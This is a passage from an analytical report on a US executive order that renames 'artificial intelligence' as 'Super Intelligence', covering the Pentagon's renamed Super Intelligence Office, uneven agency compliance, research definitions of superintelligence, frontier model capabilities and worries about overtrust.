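The renaming probably caused the website's redesign, because the site needed a new name, logo and address. It may also have caused the names to disappear from the site, since the office might otherwise have left the old page alone. But the missing pages are not evidence that the renaming caused people to leave their jobs, and the office's list of leaders had already shrunk once, in spring 2025, when it was still the CDAO.

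A copy of AI.mil saved in the first days of November would be the most useful evidence. If the names were already gone, the redesign couldn't explain their removal. If all of them were still there, the redesign probably explains why they disappeared from the site, though an out-of-date page could have listed people who had left weeks earlier.

No later news report about the site's contents had turned up by early December, so the office may have changed the leadership page again.

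### The case for disclosure

Savan Kong, who now runs an AI startup called Your Roster, objects to removing information about leaders during a transition because he thinks it makes people trust the office less and makes the change harder. He and others told Vincent that companies, Congress and military personnel need to know who is accountable for the tools the office supplies.

Some of these groups depend on the website more than others. A congressional committee can ask the Pentagon for a name and will usually get one. A small company with a product that might work with Maven has less leverage, and so does a reporter or voter who wants to know which official is responsible for software that helps choose targets.

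A former US military official, speaking anonymously, made a stronger claim to Vincent, saying that AI, and Maven especially, is so "interwoven" with military networks that secrecy creates a real risk of misuse. Leaving a name off a web page can't create that risk by itself, because commanders, lawyers and inspectors inside the department can supervise a program whose director isn't publicly known. But the public record on Maven was already thin, with a classified evaluation and hardly any published accuracy figures, so the name of the person in charge matters more than it would for an ordinary software program.

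The CDAO had named Maven's director on its public website earlier in the year, and Stanley has described the software's part in the war with Iran to Congress and at conferences. These disclosures would be hard to reconcile with an argument that publishing the names of people who run wartime software puts them at risk. Vincent does not report the department making that argument.

### How the rest of the government changed its wording

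Other agencies started using the new term well before the Pentagon renamed its AI office, one of them before there was an order to do so.

On September 22, shortly after Trump's speech at the UN, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the bureau in charge of US missions to international organizations. He told staff to change every reference to "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents and positions, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), an Associated Press story. US representatives were using "SI" at the Security Council the next day, a week before Trump signed the order.

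Drager acted on what the president had said he wanted, before any formal instruction existed. The same eagerness could help explain why the Pentagon also dropped "Chief Digital and" from the office's name. An official who wanted to please Trump might have preferred a name with little in it except the new term. No direct evidence supports this explanation, but it is at least as plausible as the Pentagon having decided to stop doing digital work.

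In October the change spread unevenly:

- **New programs** were the easy cases because they had no old name to replace. On October 7 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality announced a "Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative", as the hospital trade group AHA noted.
- **The White House** was slower than its own order. On October 8 Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", but his staff hadn't stopped using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which was relaying a report by Axios.
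- **The State Department** extended the change from Drager's bureau to the whole department. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported on October 20 that an internal cable covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles. It left legal language and historical records alone.
- **The Navy** issued its own instruction that week. Simkins (2026), in *A ‘super’ rebrand*, called it "one of the first services" to require the new term.

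More than three weeks after Trump signed the order, most of the military services had apparently not issued an instruction like the Navy's. The Navy acted three weeks before the CDAO changed its name. Parts of the Pentagon seem to have been carrying out the order on their own schedules.

There is weaker evidence that four civilian departments had retitled their chief AI officers by mid-November. The October cable supports the claim about State, because it covered official titles. The claim about Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs rests on Military AI's secondhand report. None of this coverage describes new powers or duties for the retitled officers, though the reporters were mostly writing about the change in wording.

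The National Institute of Standards and Technology had posted its notice about the new term by early October. The institute is worth watching because companies around the world use its publications. Its best-known publication on this subject, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, came out in 2023. The order doesn't require the institute to rewrite old documents, so the title of the next edition will better show whether it has adopted the new term.

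### Agencies that use both terms

Giella reported that officials had mostly complied with the order by December 6, but that several large agencies still had both terms on their websites.

The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global supply chain for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". Further down, the page uses "AI" four times. The initiative is older than the order, and the order covers websites, so someone probably updated the top of the page and missed the rest, rather than leaving "AI" there deliberately.

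The Energy Department announced new awards under the Genesis Mission, the government's program for using AI in science, to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence". Half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, an acronym that would no longer fit if the department changed "AI" to "SI". Researchers probably chose these names when they applied for the money. The department left the names alone but used the new term in its own announcement, so it is arguably following the order.

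These examples are real, but they don't show how common the problem is. Giella gives no count behind "mostly compliant", and a reporter writing about confusion will naturally pick confusing pages. A better test, which no one appears to have run, would take a random sample of the pages each agency published after September 29 and count how many still use "AI" outside proper names and legal citations.

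The State Department changed the wording at the top of the Pax Silica page and left the rest of the text in place, so an agency can adopt the new term without taking anything down. Nothing in the order told the SIO to remove its list of leaders from the Pentagon's website, so the removal wasn't a matter of compliance.

Reporters don't appear to have checked whether Treasury or Veterans Affairs also published less about their AI staff after changing the titles. A similar drop at those departments would suggest that the cause was how agencies were carrying out the order, while no drop would make a cause inside the Pentagon more likely.

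The two meanings are easy to confuse, even in Newsweek's own article. Its headline refers to a "superintelligence rebrand", and Giella writes in the second paragraph that the order tells agencies to say "SI or superintelligence". She explains only later that the industry's term is one word and Trump's is two. A reader who stopped before that explanation would think the government had adopted the researchers' term.

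### California and Congress

In a September 30 order, Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Trump's order applies only to federal agencies, so the two don't conflict legally, though Giella writes that Newsom's directly contradicts it.

Newsom's order is therefore good evidence of political resistance and weak evidence that the federal change is failing.

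On December 1, Representative Ted Lieu guaranteed on X that Congress will generally not call AI "SI" from next year. That claim is easier to test. Congress never had to follow Trump's order, so Lieu is partly predicting that it will keep doing what it already does. Most bills also have to fit into statutes that say "artificial intelligence", which gives even Trump's supporters a practical reason to keep the old term.

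However, the House voted narrowly in July to make "Department of War" official, which shows that lawmakers will sometimes write one of Trump's preferred names into a bill, although a new Congress takes office in January. "Guarantee" is too strong a word for a prediction about 535 members of Congress, but Lieu is probably right about most legislation, at least until someone introduces a bill with a new definition.

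The annual defense policy bill will be the most relevant test of the SIO's new name. If lawmakers next year assign duties to the "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer", the old name will remain the legal one. If they write "Super Intelligence Office", Lieu could still be right, because a bill can use an office's proper name and call the technology AI everywhere else.

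## Whether the name fits

Representative Ted Lieu's condition for saying "SI" is that a frontier model be at or near real superintelligence, which is also a fair test of the Pentagon's new name. Frontier models have come much closer to that standard in the past year, at least in mathematics and programming, but most of the SIO's programs are still far from it.

### What researchers mean by "superintelligence"

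In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design a better one, which could then do the same. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

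The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known modern definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used the word for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He pointed out that the chess program Deep Fritz didn't qualify, because it was good only at chess. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) lists general wisdom and social skills alongside scientific creativity, so a machine that was brilliant only at science wouldn't qualify either.

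Bostrom's definition leaves open how the system works. It could think better than people, or about as well but far faster, or it could combine many smaller minds into one very capable group. The last possibility has become less abstract now that companies run thousands of AI agents on a single problem.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale for systems partway to superintelligence, which neither Good nor Bostrom had offered. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. The scale rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

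AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was Superhuman on this scale in 2023, but only at that one task. The researchers reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is Superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and said nobody had built one. They rated ChatGPT "Emerging", the lowest level for general systems.

AI companies mostly use "superintelligence" for something they hope to build. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's leaders applied it to future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, recently wrote about the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's boss, Mark Zuckerberg, has used the word more loosely. His *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) describes an assistant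 that would help people pursue their own goals, which sounds more like a product.

People who want to stop superintelligence mean much the same thing by it as most of the people who want to build it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, describes AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories want development banned until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

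### Four systems and two definitions

The table puts four systems through the statutory definition of AI, which the September order borrowed for "Super Intelligence", and through Bostrom's definition.

| System | Statutory definition | Bostrom's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | Yes. People set its objective, and it decides where each message goes | No. It sorts mail and does nothing else |
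| Image detector like Maven's | Yes. It predicts what an object is, and an analyst may act on that | No. It has one narrow skill |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Yes. It makes recommendations and decisions for goals that users give it | No, though it beats leading experts in some fields |
| Hypothetical system far better than experts at everything | Yes, as long as people set its objectives | Yes |

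The federal government's term "Super Intelligence" therefore covers all four, though only the hypothetical one is a superintelligence. The statement "the Pentagon uses Super Intelligence" would be true even if the department's most advanced system were the spam filter.

The image detector is the example closest to what the SIO is known for. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved a lot since then. But even a detector that never made a mistake would fail Bostrom's test, as Deep Fritz does, because it couldn't do other tasks, such as planning a supply route or writing a letter.

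The War Data Platform, one of the two programs that the department named in its November announcement, might not meet the statutory definition of AI, let alone count as a superintelligence. A system that only stores and passes on records doesn't make predictions, recommendations or decisions, though software built on top of it may well do so.

The broad statutory definition is reasonable. A rule about keeping an inventory of government AI, for example, should cover simple systems as well as advanced ones, since a crude program can still wrongly deny someone a benefit. The definition works well enough under a modest label like "artificial intelligence", but the word "super" makes the label misleading.

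### How close frontier models are

Only the frontier model's row is open to serious argument, and the evidence there has changed quickly.

The best evidence for the new name comes from mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said he was "far outpaced" by Claude near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

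In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves for the method. This looks a bit like Bostrom's group of smaller minds, but the agents were working on one problem, and his group would have to outperform people across many very general fields.

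Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The model was therefore far from able to solve any problem it was given. This doesn't show that it was worse than human mathematicians, who may have failed on many of the same problems.

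The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon" in programming, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

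Twenty-seven hours is less than a normal working week, and the model still fails half of the tasks of that length. Experts often spend months on one project. METR estimates, however, that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

The evidence is much thinner on "virtually all domains". Some models guess when they can't answer correctly, which is a weakness that matters for military use. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. In October the firm had measured a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Frontier models therefore differ widely in how often they guess, and a military user would want to know which kind was answering.

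Military judgment is harder to score than a proof. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices agreed with the experts' in many ways but differed in others. The experiment couldn't establish whose choices were better, because a fictional crisis has no correct answers to check them against, and the models it tested are now badly out of date. Nobody seems to have published evidence that today's models have better judgment than experienced commanders.

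Forecasters also disagree about how far off broad expertise is. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Bostrom's standard for superintelligence is higher still. But the 2050 estimate is probably too late, because the panel answered before this autumn's proofs and recent forecasts had mostly been too slow, as Benjamin Todd found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

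The best models have surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics, but nobody has shown that they do so in nearly every field. The Pentagon also may not have those models. AI developers' internal systems produced several of the year's best results, while GenAI.mil launched with government versions of commercial models. Pentagon vendors also had to remove Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, from their work for the department after its dispute with Anthropic.

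### The case for the name

Supporters of the name can fairly say that the old one no longer fits the best AI. Trump's order describes today's capabilities as increasingly representing "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that adopting the term acknowledges the direction of a technological revolution already under way. That claim is more careful than saying superintelligence has arrived, and the proofs and time horizons support it.

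But the order applies the name to everything that counts as AI, and spam filters haven't outgrown anything.

Trump himself has mostly objected to the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he was already objecting to it in July 2025, when he launched his AI Action Plan and called the technology "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that after signing the September order, he called "artificial" a "fake word" and said it made the technology sound like a hoax. According to Stanciuc, the White House said in its fact sheet that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

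"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is still real light. Trump reads the term in the first sense, and most engineers read it in the second. He isn't the first to find it awkward. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1969 that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", as quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP story.

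David Litt's objection is the reverse of Trump's. In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026) argues that the usual language already emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little. If he is right, the government removed the more useful half of the term, because "artificial" at least tells people that they are dealing with a machine.

The name is confusing at the Pentagon, where "intelligence" usually means information about an enemy. Someone who had never heard of the September order could easily take the Super Intelligence Office for a spy agency. The government's Super Intelligence Task Force makes that mistake more likely, because the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it.

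The remaining argument for the name is that it signals ambition. According to Vincent, Trump and his staff suggested that the new term would keep the government committed to speeding up the technology and countering America's adversaries. Trump has said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", which Hendrix connects to Trump's wish to look dominant. The argument suits the Pentagon better than it would a civilian department, since Stanley introduced the office's name as a signal of the department's direction.

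The SIO's staff mostly help the military use existing AI, and the department has not announced a project at the office to build a superintelligence. Many offices are reasonably named for a goal they haven't fully met. The Missile Defense Agency, for example, can't stop every missile, but its staff do work on stopping them. If the SIO's ambition is to spread useful software faster, "Super Intelligence" is an odd name for that goal.

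A foreign official who took the name literally might also conclude that the United States has a military program to build superintelligence, and might want one too. There is no public evidence that anyone has made this mistake, and a competent intelligence service could look up the order, but the department gains little by taking the risk.

### The case against it

Terrill writes that some experts consider the name "more aspirational than accurate". This is the most common criticism, though others word it differently. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, explained the problem to AFP in a story carried by eNCA: "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence as well as simulating it.

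The government would reply that the term means what the order says it means. Under that definition, a federal employee can correctly call a spam filter "SI". But the definition helps only people who have the order in front of them, such as lawyers, and not a soldier or voter who sees only the name. Trump himself doesn't always treat the term as a neutral label. According to Giella, he said on December 4 that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that".

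Few experts have publicly judged whether the Pentagon office's name fits. Terrill's article is about the Pentagon, but the judgment it reports is about the federal term. Vincent writes that the change in terminology doesn't mark a technological milestone. Savan Kong and the former military official who spoke to Vincent didn't say whether the name is accurate. The case against the office's name therefore rests mostly on general arguments about the term and on what the office is known to do.

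#### Confusion about limits on superintelligence

In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that Trump has entered a debate about whether AI will lead to a utopia or a disaster. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to bring great prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a superintelligence could wipe out humanity if people built it before learning to control it. The government now uses nearly the same word for existing systems that this debate uses for one that doesn't exist yet.

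The new name could make public opinion about superintelligence harder to measure. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If a pollster asked the same people next year whether the Pentagon should use "super intelligence", some would think of a chatbot that summarizes documents and others would think of the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so the answers would be almost impossible to interpret. A politician could then quote support for the chatbot as support for the machine, or the reverse.

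Listeners could easily misunderstand the new term in conversation. On November 13, the day the Pentagon renamed the office, a failure had grounded flights across the United States. A reporter suggested to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin that the cause might be related to AI, and Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here", before saying that he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin was almost joking. But a listener who knew only the research term could have thought Mullin was declining to rule out that a superintelligence had grounded the flights.

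Defenders can point out that a law can define its own terms, as the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does. Courts would use that definition, whatever the Pentagon called its office. The name is more likely to damage public debate, where people don't stop to read definitions. But it may also make people pay more attention to superintelligence, which would please those who want to limit it.

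If a company builds something that meets Bostrom's definition, the government may also need another name for it, because federal agencies will already be using "Super Intelligence" for everything, including spam filters. They could call the new system "artificial superintelligence", but even that would be awkward because the order tells them to avoid "artificial intelligence".

#### Overtrust

An analyst who thinks a system is "super" may check its work less carefully. With Maven, that could mean accepting a wrong label on a truck that later becomes a target. The worry is plausible. In two studies with 1,019 participants in total, Markus Langer and colleagues varied the term for a decision-making system (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2022). The choice of term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

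The effect can also be to reduce trust. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu found in a 2024 study of product descriptions that mentioning "artificial intelligence" made people less willing to buy, especially when the product seemed risky. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, expects something similar from the new term. He told AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" sounds "far more worrisome".

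Critics therefore predict both that the name will make people trust AI too much and that it will scare them. Each could be true of a different group. A young officer who likes new technology might trust "SI" more, while a voter living next to a planned data center might trust it less. But neither prediction deserves much weight without a test.

The most relevant military experiment tested how people use AI advice, not how they respond to names. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on the office's 2025 move, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among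 people who knew a lot.

This suggests that training may matter more than the name. By May the department had trained only a small share of GenAI.mil's users, so many of the others may be in the group that knows just enough to trust the software too much. Users also rarely see the office's name in their work. An analyst using Maven will probably care more about what the software got wrong last week than about what the office is called.

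Polls don't settle the question either. YouGov found in late September that 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence", according to Lawler. That clearly shows which name people prefer, but it doesn't measure trust. A Quinnipiac poll in the AFP story found 25% of voters satisfied with Trump's approach to AI and 58% dissatisfied, which measures their opinion of him and his policies.

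No published poll or experiment appears to have tested whether "Super Intelligence" makes people trust a system more than "artificial intelligence" does. The Pentagon could test this cheaply by giving two groups of analysts the same 200 image detections, 20 of them wrong, and calling the software "AI" for one group and "SI" for the other. If the "SI" group accepted clearly more of the 20 errors, the critics would have evidence that the department should take seriously.

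### The gulf, the lake and the Department of War

Trump has renamed many things, so the choice of "Super Intelligence" may have more to do with his habits than with AI. Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, groups it with the White House's efforts to rename the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario. The closest comparison is the renaming of the SIO's parent department as the Department of War.

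Of these names, "Super Intelligence" is the most likely to lead someone to a bad decision, because it describes how capable a technology is and is wrong about most of the technology it covers. "Gulf of America" may annoy Mexico, but it doesn't mislead sailors about the water. Critics may dislike the emphasis of "Department of War", but the department does fight wars.

The earlier renamings also help in judging how much companies' use of the term proves. One of Lawler's sources compared "SI" to "Gulf of America", which many oil executives adopted in their communications. Some AI companies' representatives said they planned to use "SI" when meeting Trump and working with the government, while others doubted that it would catch on elsewhere. An industry lobbyist told AFP that the term "isn't a fight you need to pick".

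A few executives have gone further. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, defended the term in a television interview, as Hendrix reports. Huang had also begun calling data centers "super intelligence factories". Both men sell AI or the chips for it and have reasons to stay on good terms with the president, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the term is accurate. Trump said "Let's see if I have any power" when he announced the name at the UN, and he seemed to see its adoption as a test of his influence.
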